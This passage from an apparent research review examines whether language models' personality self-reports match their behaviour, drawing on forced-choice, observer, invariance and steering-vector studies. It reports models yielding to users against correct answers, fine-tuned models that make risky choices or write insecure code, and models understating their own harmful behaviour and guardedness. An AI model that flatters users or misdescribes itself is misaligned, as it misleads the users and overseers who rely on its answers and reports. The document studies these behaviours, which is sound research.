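Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the shopping survey, compared forced choice with ratings in six models in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*. They gave the models no personas and asked how well 120 statements described each model's "nature as an AI". In the rating version, the model scored each statement from 1 to 7. In the forced-choice version, it ranked three statements at a time, each about a different trait. The statements in each trio differed in desirability by at most two points on a ten-point scale, and the researchers presented every trio in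 all six orders.

Both formats produced the same rough profile, with high conscientiousness and agreeableness, middling openness, and low neuroticism and extraversion. Under forced choice, extraversion was much lower and conscientiousness stood out more clearly from agreeableness. The shared profile suggests that the general shape of the models' self-descriptions doesn't depend on the rating scale. But with a gap of two points, desirability could still affect the rankings, and a model that simply described a good assistant could produce this profile in both formats.

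Li and colleagues also report higher consistency for forced choice (0.78 to 0.93) than for ratings (0.33 to 0.85), but these figures aren't comparable because they come from different indices. The forced-choice index counts how often a model keeps two statements in the same order when their positions change, and random rankings would score about 0.66. The rating index compares forward-keyed answers with flipped reverse-keyed ones, so a model that always chose the midpoint would score a perfect 1.

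GPT-4o's low rating value of 0.73 means that its two averages differed by about 1.9 points on the seven-point scale, and Llama 3.1 8B's 0.33 means that its averages differed by about 4.7 points. We would expect a directional response bias to produce gaps this large.

Forced choice has its own scoring problem. In this study, a forward-keyed statement earned one point for first place, none for second and minus one for third, with the points reversed for reverse-keyed statements. If all three statements are forward-keyed, the points add up to zero, so a model can gain on conscientiousness only by losing on another trait. A model that was more conscientious, agreeable and open than another could get the same scores.

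Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, used a statistical model designed to avoid this. The model assumes that each statement's appeal depends on the respondent's trait level, and that the answer depends on the difference in appeal between the two statements being compared. This lets the researchers estimate trait levels on a common scale instead of counting how often each statement was chosen.

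They arranged 60 statements in 30 pairs. The statements in each pair measured different traits, and their desirability differed by at most 0.18 on a nine-point scale. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered as 50 personas with known trait levels. Each persona answered the pairs and also gave ordinary ratings of the same statements. It did both once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to make the best possible impression.

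Across nine models and five traits, the instruction to impress shifted scores significantly in all 45 comparisons with ratings, but in only four of 45 with forced choice. Noise could explain part of this difference, since 30 choices carry less information than 60 ratings, which makes a shift harder to detect. But the average profiles of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also moved much less under forced choice, so the format did weaken the shared factor this prompt induced. Forced-choice scores matched the personas' assigned trait levels somewhat less well than ratings did, although most of the models' average correlations stayed above 0.50.

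This experiment tests whether a format limits how much a model's answers shift when it is told to look good. A model that always tried to look good might show no shift between the two instructions. Okada and colleagues also measured how well the models portrayed assigned characters, so their results don't establish what the models are like by default.

### Asking an observer

An observer can judge how a model talks without asking it to describe itself. Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, had GPT-4o play 100 characters, each with an assigned strength on every Big Five trait. For each character, other copies of GPT-4o played 15 observers: five friends, five relatives and five colleagues. After five conversations, each observer completed a 50-item questionnaire about the character using only the dialogues. Human raters also judged a small sample of the characters from these conversations.

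The correlations for four of the traits were:

| Comparison | Openness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned level and self-rating | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Assigned level and observers' rating | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Human rating and self-rating | −0.25 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Human rating and observers' rating | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

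The self-ratings followed the assigned levels almost perfectly because the personality description was in the prompt when the model rated itself, so it only had to match words like "timid" and "silent" with the right items. The observers had a harder task, and their ratings show that the description also changed how the characters talked. But GPT-4o played both the characters and the observers, so the observer ratings might reflect the same stereotype of a shy person that shaped the characters. The human ratings make this less of a concern for extraversion and agreeableness than for openness and neuroticism, where agreement was weaker.

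The average levels may be more informative about GPT-4o itself. Observers rated the characters 0.91 points higher on agreeableness than the characters rated themselves, a gap of 1.07 standard deviations. In human research, the corresponding gaps are below 0.27 on every trait. Huang and Hadfi suspect that training models to follow users' preferences biases their self-ratings.

However, the self-ratings tracked the instructions very closely, so it seems at least as likely that GPT-4o's responses were too polite for a disagreeable character. If so, a default disposition of the model was affecting its responses despite the persona. A constant shift like this would not change the correlations. But lenient observers would produce the same gap, so researchers would need to compare the average ratings with those from human raters or a different observer model.

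Agreement can be poor without personas too. The profiles based on reply probabilities, described earlier, agreed only weakly with the same models' questionnaire scores.

### Does the questionnaire work the same way in models and people?

Giving a model's score its human meaning requires measurement invariance. *Position*, a paper that calls for tests designed specifically for AI, explains the idea. As Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define it, respondents with the same level of a trait must have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. In the notation used earlier, an answer is

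X(j) = μ(j) + b(j)·T + e(j)

and invariance requires the general appeal of the item μ(j), the loading b(j) and the distribution of the noise to be the same for models and people. Suppose a model agrees with "I like to go to parties" one point less than an equally extraverted person would, because it can't go to parties. A scale full of such items would make the model look too introverted even if it answered every item consistently.

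Sühr and colleagues illustrate a failure of invariance with an item about being inventive, from the openness scale of the BFI-2. Among 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on openness, so openness accounted for 36% of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so openness accounted for about 6%. The researchers conclude that the item can't measure the personality of language models. They also had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to each one in every run.

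That conclusion is too broad for the same reason as the one Peereboom and colleagues drew from repeated runs. If GPT-4's openness was constant, it couldn't have produced a loading of 0.60. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, and report that they also found no invariance when they created variation with personas or a random first answer.

Meyer and colleagues' results from 56 models are better evidence, because traits could vary between models. Average answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated positively across the models but negatively across people, so the two kinds of item don't relate to the same underlying factor in the same way in both groups.

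Giving a model personas can bring the factor structure of its answers closer to the human one. In an exploratory factor analysis by Serapio-García and colleagues, more than 72% of the IPIP-NEO items loaded on the expected factor for GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, but fewer than 45% did for Llama 2-Chat 7B. They warned against relying on this analysis because they had reused the same biographies many times. Even a perfect match would mainly show that a model has learned how traits correlate in people.

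Without invariance, researchers can't assume that a model with a neuroticism score of 2.7 has the same level of the trait as a person with that score, or that the score predicts the same behaviour in both. Similar averages don't establish invariance. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages on a five-point scale are often near the midpoint, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample, and a model can also score there by giving every item the same answer.

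### Traits with a structure of their own

A model could still have stable traits that human questionnaires don't capture. Sühr and colleagues suggest that some human characteristics, such as anxiety or trust, might be meaningless for models, while others might matter only for models. For example, a lasting disposition towards caution might make a model report more conscientiousness and less extraversion and openness. Its answers would then fail a test for the five human factors, even though the disposition was real and affected many of them.

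This is a reasonable reply, but it could be used to excuse almost any pattern of correlations. A preference for high numbers is also stable and has a structure different from the human one. Researchers who propose caution as a trait should therefore state in advance which answers it should and shouldn't affect. They could estimate its structure in one group of models, then test the prediction in another group with newly written items. Invariance isn't guaranteed even between models, because the same item could indicate caution in one model and only brevity in another.

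The proposed trait would also have to pass the comparisons in Campbell and Fiske's matrix. Researchers could measure caution with scales written for models and with ratings by observers who hadn't seen the models' answers. The two measures of caution should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with verbosity, even when verbosity is measured by the same method.

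## Do the self-reports match what the model does?

A model that describes itself as cautious should also act cautiously, for example by turning down risky bets. Checking this works like Campbell and Fiske's matrix, with behaviour as the second method. The test is hard to pass by accident, because much of what makes questionnaire answers agree with each other is absent outside questionnaires. A habit of choosing high numbers, for instance, can't affect a written reply to someone who wants advice about a loan.

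Suppose many models fill in a questionnaire about caution and then do a task. Write the self-report S and the behaviour B as

S = T + H + e and B = T + G + u

where T is the trait, H is anything else that affects how a model answers questionnaires, G is anything else that affects its behaviour in the task, and e and u are noise. If T is unrelated to H and G, then

cov(S, B) = var(T) + cov(H, G).

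Let S and B each have a variance of 1, with T contributing 0.2 to each and H contributing 0.6 to S. Two questionnaires in the same format will then correlate at 0.8, but each will correlate with the behaviour at only 0.2. If the models didn't differ in the trait and H contributed 0.8, the questionnaires would still correlate at 0.8, but their correlation with the behaviour would be zero, as long as H and G were unrelated.

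A prompt can make a model's self-reports and behavior correlate. If an instruction to act as a nervous accountant is present during both the questionnaire and the task, it can raise both reported caution and cautious play. When one model produces every row of data, the prompt can cause the whole correlation, as it could with the social media posts in the study by Serapio-García and colleagues. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the instruction out of the task or by comparing different models under the same neutral prompt.

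### Questions about what assistants do

Questionnaires designed for people could fail this test simply because their items cover the wrong things. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras therefore wrote 300 new items about things assistants do, such as giving more background than the user asked for. Models were also unlikely to have memorised new items. Of the 300 items, 240 were statements to agree or disagree with, and 60 described a situation and offered four possible replies. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, in a fresh context each time.

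A factor analysis of the ordinary statements produced five factors, and 100 items each clearly belonged to one of them. Responsiveness means adapting to the user and engaging with the request, deference means staying within the instructions and withholding judgment, and guardedness means refusing or being careful. Boldness means being original and opinionated, and verbosity means adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of more help. The same factors appeared when Contreras averaged each model's runs, so they come from differences between models, not from random variation between runs.

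To measure behaviour, Contreras gave the models 20 everyday requests and collected 2,500 replies. A panel of three models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. No judge model rated replies from a model made by its own developer. The last three columns give correlations across the 25 models.

| Scale | Alpha | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and judge models | People and judge models |
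|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | 0.97 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | 0.94 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.93 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The alphas are excellent, but the models' self-descriptions barely predict how people rate their replies. Guardedness is the clearest case because people and judge models agreed most about it, so the models evidently differ in how guarded they are. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as nearly two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick also described itself as less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

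Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.70, but when Contreras analysed the 20 requests separately, the correlation was positive for 13 of them and averaged 0.22. Self-reported verbosity correlated only weakly with the number of words in a reply (0.12) and more strongly with how often a model offered to do something further (0.35), which is closer to what the items ask about.

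On responsiveness, the self-reports agreed much better with the judge models' ratings than with people's. Differences in length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't explain this. Language models may have learned similar associations about how a helpful assistant sounds, which could affect both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. The gap in agreement was only just significant (p = 0.042) and wouldn't be significant after correcting for testing five scales. Still, a researcher who used only judge models to validate the scale would have gotten a misleadingly good result.

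The question format also mattered. Contreras compared the ordinary statements with four-reply items on the same subjects, and the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated (an average correlation of −0.067). Each subject had only five four-reply items, so the scores may be imprecise. But models describe their own behaviour in both formats, so an average this close to zero suggests that the high alphas depend heavily on the format.

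### Could noise be hiding a real link?

A weak correlation with behaviour might only mean that the researchers measured the behaviour badly. People often disagreed about individual replies, and each model's score rested on a median of 37 ratings. To estimate the reliability of these scores, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings in half at random and compared the halves. The reliability ranged from 0.31 to 0.62. The standard correction for noise is

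corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of S × reliability of B).

Correcting for noise raises the correlation for verbosity from 0.40 to 0.71. For guardedness, it changes the correlation from −0.14 to −0.18, and the other three corrected correlations lie between −0.18 and 0.26. Noise shrinks a correlation by a certain proportion, so it can reduce 0.7 to 0.4 but not to nearly zero.

The correction doesn't help with the small number of models. With 25 models, the interval around each correlation extends roughly 0.35 to 0.45 on either side, and Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The average over the five scales is more precise, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Dividing the upper end by 0.66, the average limit that noise places on these correlations, gives about 0.27. So the data are evidence against a strong link on average, but they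 don't rule out a moderate link on any one scale.

The choice of requests is a more serious weakness. Only four of the 20 were meant to bring out guardedness, and a request for a restaurant recommendation, for example, gives a model little opportunity to be guarded. On those four requests, self-reported guardedness correlated with people's ratings at 0.35, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.62. But the correlation for responsiveness was −0.42 on its own four requests, where the ratings had almost no reliability, so neither figure is good evidence. A study with many more requests for each scale would be a better test.

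Scoring mistakes can also distort these results. An earlier version of the analysis did not reverse-score some items that count against a factor. For guardedness, the wrong scores correlated at −0.42 with the right ones, and correcting them removed an apparent link to behaviour.

### Personality scores and choices

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers on two human questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory and one on self-regulation, with their choices in tasks. In a card game, a model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties. A word-association task measured stereotyping. The researchers assessed honesty by checking whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy and whether that confidence stayed the same on review. To measure sycophancy, they had the model answer a moral dilemma, then answer again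 after seeing a user's opposing opinion.

The researchers first compared six models before and after assistant training. Training reduced the variability of the Big Five scores by 40% and made the relationships between traits more like those in people. They then tested 12 assistant-trained models on the tasks. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance.

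If the scores and the behaviour were unrelated, we would expect only about 5% of the links to be significant, so the self-reports may carry some information about behaviour, unless repeated runs of the same models made the tests too lenient. The 52% suggests that human research doesn't help us interpret that information. Without measurement invariance, we have no strong reason to expect the links to have the same direction as in humans.

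The results for individual models are weaker evidence against traits than they seem. Han and colleagues analysed each model across different temperatures, system prompts (standing instructions before the conversation) and repeated runs. A trait that stays constant can't produce a link in that analysis, so results near chance don't count against such a trait. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, with 82% of its links in the human direction, and one such result among 12 models isn't very surprising.

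Their experiment with personas is more informative, because the persona was present in both the questionnaire and the task. The researchers used logistic regression to test whether a model's scores predicted that it had been given an agreeable persona. In the result they highlight, the coefficient was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy. A one-standard-deviation increase in reported agreeableness thus multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by about 52, compared with 1.03 for sycophancy. Other ways of writing the persona gave sycophancy coefficients between −0.05 and 0.32. Personas written to raise self-control also changed the self-reports without clearly affecting risk-taking.

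A prompt can strongly affect questionnaire answers while barely changing a supposedly related choice. But an agreeable person doesn't have to change their mind about a moral dilemma, and sycophancy is only one way to be agreeable. In Huang and Hadfi's study, assigned personalities did change how GPT-4o's characters talked, according to both human and model observers.

### Asking about one specific act

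Even in people, broad traits predict single acts poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, while intentions to do a specific thing predict it at about 0.47. Largely the same team therefore compared questions about broad traits with questions about specific intentions in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. For example, a model might be asked whether it is cautious in general or whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this game. The wording of the intention questions came from the theory of planned behaviour, which explains acts by people's attitudes, the social pressure they feel, their sense of control and their intentions.

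For each of the four tasks, the researchers wrote questionnaires about two policies. For sycophancy, the policies were judging independently and deferring when uncertain. Eleven models answered under 27 combinations of settings for each policy, and the researchers scored their behaviour by how well it fitted that policy. The models did the task either in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a separate one. The table gives the average within-model correlation between self-reports and behaviour, using self-reported attitude for honesty and self-reported intention for the other tasks.

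| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | No clear change |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

When the questionnaire and the task share a conversation, the questionnaire becomes part of the task's prompt. After answering questions about judging independently, models almost never gave in to the user's opinion. When the task came in a separate conversation, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave in roughly 75% to 100% of the time. The self-reports changed much less. The correlation of 0.47 therefore came largely from the questionnaire's influence on behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend using separate conversations to predict how a model will behave in use, which seems right.

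Unusually, the correlations from separate conversations can detect a constant disposition in one model. Suppose a model gives in to the user 10% of the time whatever the settings. Its behaviour scores 0.9 for fit with the independent policy and 0.1 for fit with the deferential one. If the model also endorses the independent policy more strongly than the deferential one, the correlation is positive. The two policies work like forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, except that they are in different rows of the table.

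But this means that each model's 54 observations aren't independent and amount to little more than one comparison between two policies. This matters for the honesty result, where Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 4.5 Haiku had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97 in separate conversations, while seven of the other eight models were at 0.15 or below. The average of 0.53 describes neither group well. The two honesty policies, adjusting confidence to the evidence and keeping it stable, also aren't opposites. A positive correlation could arise because one of them is easier to endorse and to follow.

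A stable habit of giving the respectable answer would be enough to explain the negative correlations for stereotyping. Most models made strongly stereotyped associations in both kinds of conversation, so if they also endorsed avoiding bias more than answering by intuition, they endorsed the policy that matched their behaviour less well. The researchers instead suggest a parallel with people whose efforts to suppress a bias can backfire, which may be true.

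Big Five scores did much worse than the specific questions, with no correlation above 0.07 on the other three tasks. The researchers accept that this comparison favours the specific questions. Only those questions changed with the policy, so only they could pick up a constant disposition. Across models, those that reported more neuroticism took less risk (a standardised coefficient of 0.63). With 11 models and eight pairs of traits and tasks, this is only a hint that Big Five scores might predict differences between models.

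Personas made the self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations. But they didn't link the self-reports to behaviour in any model where that link had been missing. A persona can therefore make self-reports stable by affecting only how the model answers questionnaires.

### Do models know themselves or just assistants in general?

When a self-report does predict behaviour, the model may simply know how AI assistants usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* by asking models to predict how often they would do something in different situations. In one of nine evaluations, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each exam subject when a user objected, then correlated the predicted and actual rates across subjects. They also asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents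 in general".

| What the model saw before predicting | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

These are averages over 12 model entries, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without extended reasoning. The newer, larger models were no better at predicting what was specific to them. When models could see the exact questions, other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own predictions did. The other models' actual behaviour matched it even more closely (0.53).

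Noise can't explain these results either. The researchers estimated the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measured rates, and self-predictions made from the exact questions typically reached about 27% of it. On some evaluations, nearly all the reliable variation was common to all the models, so a model had little opportunity to show special knowledge of itself. But self-predictions were also poor on the evaluations of customer-service agents, where much more of the reliable variation was specific to each model.

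The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they predicted rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This fits the social desirability bias found in questionnaires. Comparing the two predictions is a good way to measure that bias because the questions differ only in whom they are about.

The correlations don't measure whether a model predicts the right overall rate. A model that predicted 30% for every subject and gave in 30% of the time would get no credit, although its prediction would be very useful. In the sycophancy evaluation, however, Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, which didn't help rank the subjects and was also the wrong overall rate. Blandfort and Pawar found that self-reports made from a description understated the measured rates by 0.19 on average.

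### When researchers already know the answer

Researchers can create a disposition in a model and then check whether the model reports it. This avoids the problem of a constant trait, because the versions before and after the change differ in a known way. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to make risky choices. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models then described themselves as risk-seeking when asked how they chose between lotteries.

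In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea with a very small change to a single layer of each model. They trained models to choose risky lotteries, write insecure code, or steer a conversation so that the other person says a target word. They then asked questions such as whether the model preferred risk or safety. The models correctly described their training in 100% of answers for risk, 85% for insecure code, and 66% and 56% for the two target words.

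So a self-report can reflect a disposition that the prompt doesn't mention, and it can reflect an unflattering one, as with the insecure code. This rules out the strongest sceptical view, that questionnaire answers are unrelated to a model's other behaviour.

The match could also arise because training a model to take risks might make words about risk more likely everywhere, including in a one-word answer about itself. Bozoukov and colleagues could reproduce the self-descriptions by adding one fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations. With the best version of this method, the shares were 100%, 87%, 66% and 61%. A single internal change could therefore affect both choices and self-descriptions without the model examining its own behaviour. But these figures measure only the self-descriptions, so they don't show whether the same vector reproduced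 the risky choices or the bad code.

Plunkett and colleagues' experiment is harder to explain by word associations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes how they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes. When choosing a flat, for example, a model might give price twice as much weight as size. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved their reports. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have got them right by describing a typical assistant.

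*Looking Inward* (2024) also reports that a model can learn to predict its own hypothetical behaviour better than another model trained on the same data can. When the researchers changed the model's behaviour, its predictions adapted. Blandfort and Pawar had less success with fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour. Its predictions about that behaviour improved, but the training also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training. The improvement didn't extend broadly to other behaviours.

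The self-reports that matched behaviour involved narrow dispositions that researchers had deliberately trained into the models. Ordinary assistant training also shapes how a model talks about itself. A developer can train a model to call itself careful without making it equally careful, and Contreras suggests that something like this explains the gap between self-report and behaviour. Researchers could test this by training a disposition into a model while also training it to describe itself in the opposite way, then checking whether its questionnaire answers match the disposition or the trained description.

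### Changing the model from the inside

Steering vectors also let researchers change a model's behaviour without retraining it or rewording the prompt. As *VSPO* (2026) explains, a persona vector is a steering vector for a trait such as sycophancy. Researchers can find steering vectors by comparing the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, under contrasting prompts or examples. If a is the activations and v is the vector, steering replaces a with

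a + β·v

A positive β pushes the model towards the trait, a negative β pushes it away, and zero leaves it unchanged.

The measurements in *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) would suit a test of self-reports. The study uses persona vectors to steer a model while it plays games such as the Dictator Game, in which a player decides how much money to share. It records the model's choices, another model's rating of how strongly its text expresses the trait, and how far its activations point along the vector. If a generosity vector produced warmer explanations but no larger gifts, it would be a vector for talking generously, and higher scores on a generosity questionnaire would be unsurprising. If the vector raised both the gifts and the questionnaire scores, the two would share at least one internal cause.

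Such a result still wouldn't show that this cause explains the model's ordinary answers. As with prompts, researchers choose how much β varies, so they can make the correlation between questionnaire and behaviour almost as large as they like by steering harder. They also need to check whether natural differences along the vector predict both the answers and the choices in unsteered models. If the vector comes from contrasting prompts, such as instructions to be generous or selfish, it may just reproduce the effect of those instructions inside the model.

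It is also hard to know what a vector represents. According to *VSPO*, a vector's effects can depend heavily on how researchers construct it, which layer they change and how strongly they steer, and one vector can affect several attributes at once. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which covers 53 traits in open-weight models, cites a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that steering vectors aren't identifiable, meaning that the observable data can't single out one correct vector. If a vector changes both reported and actual caution, that is therefore good evidence that the two can change together, but weaker evidence that the vector is the model's own representation of caution.
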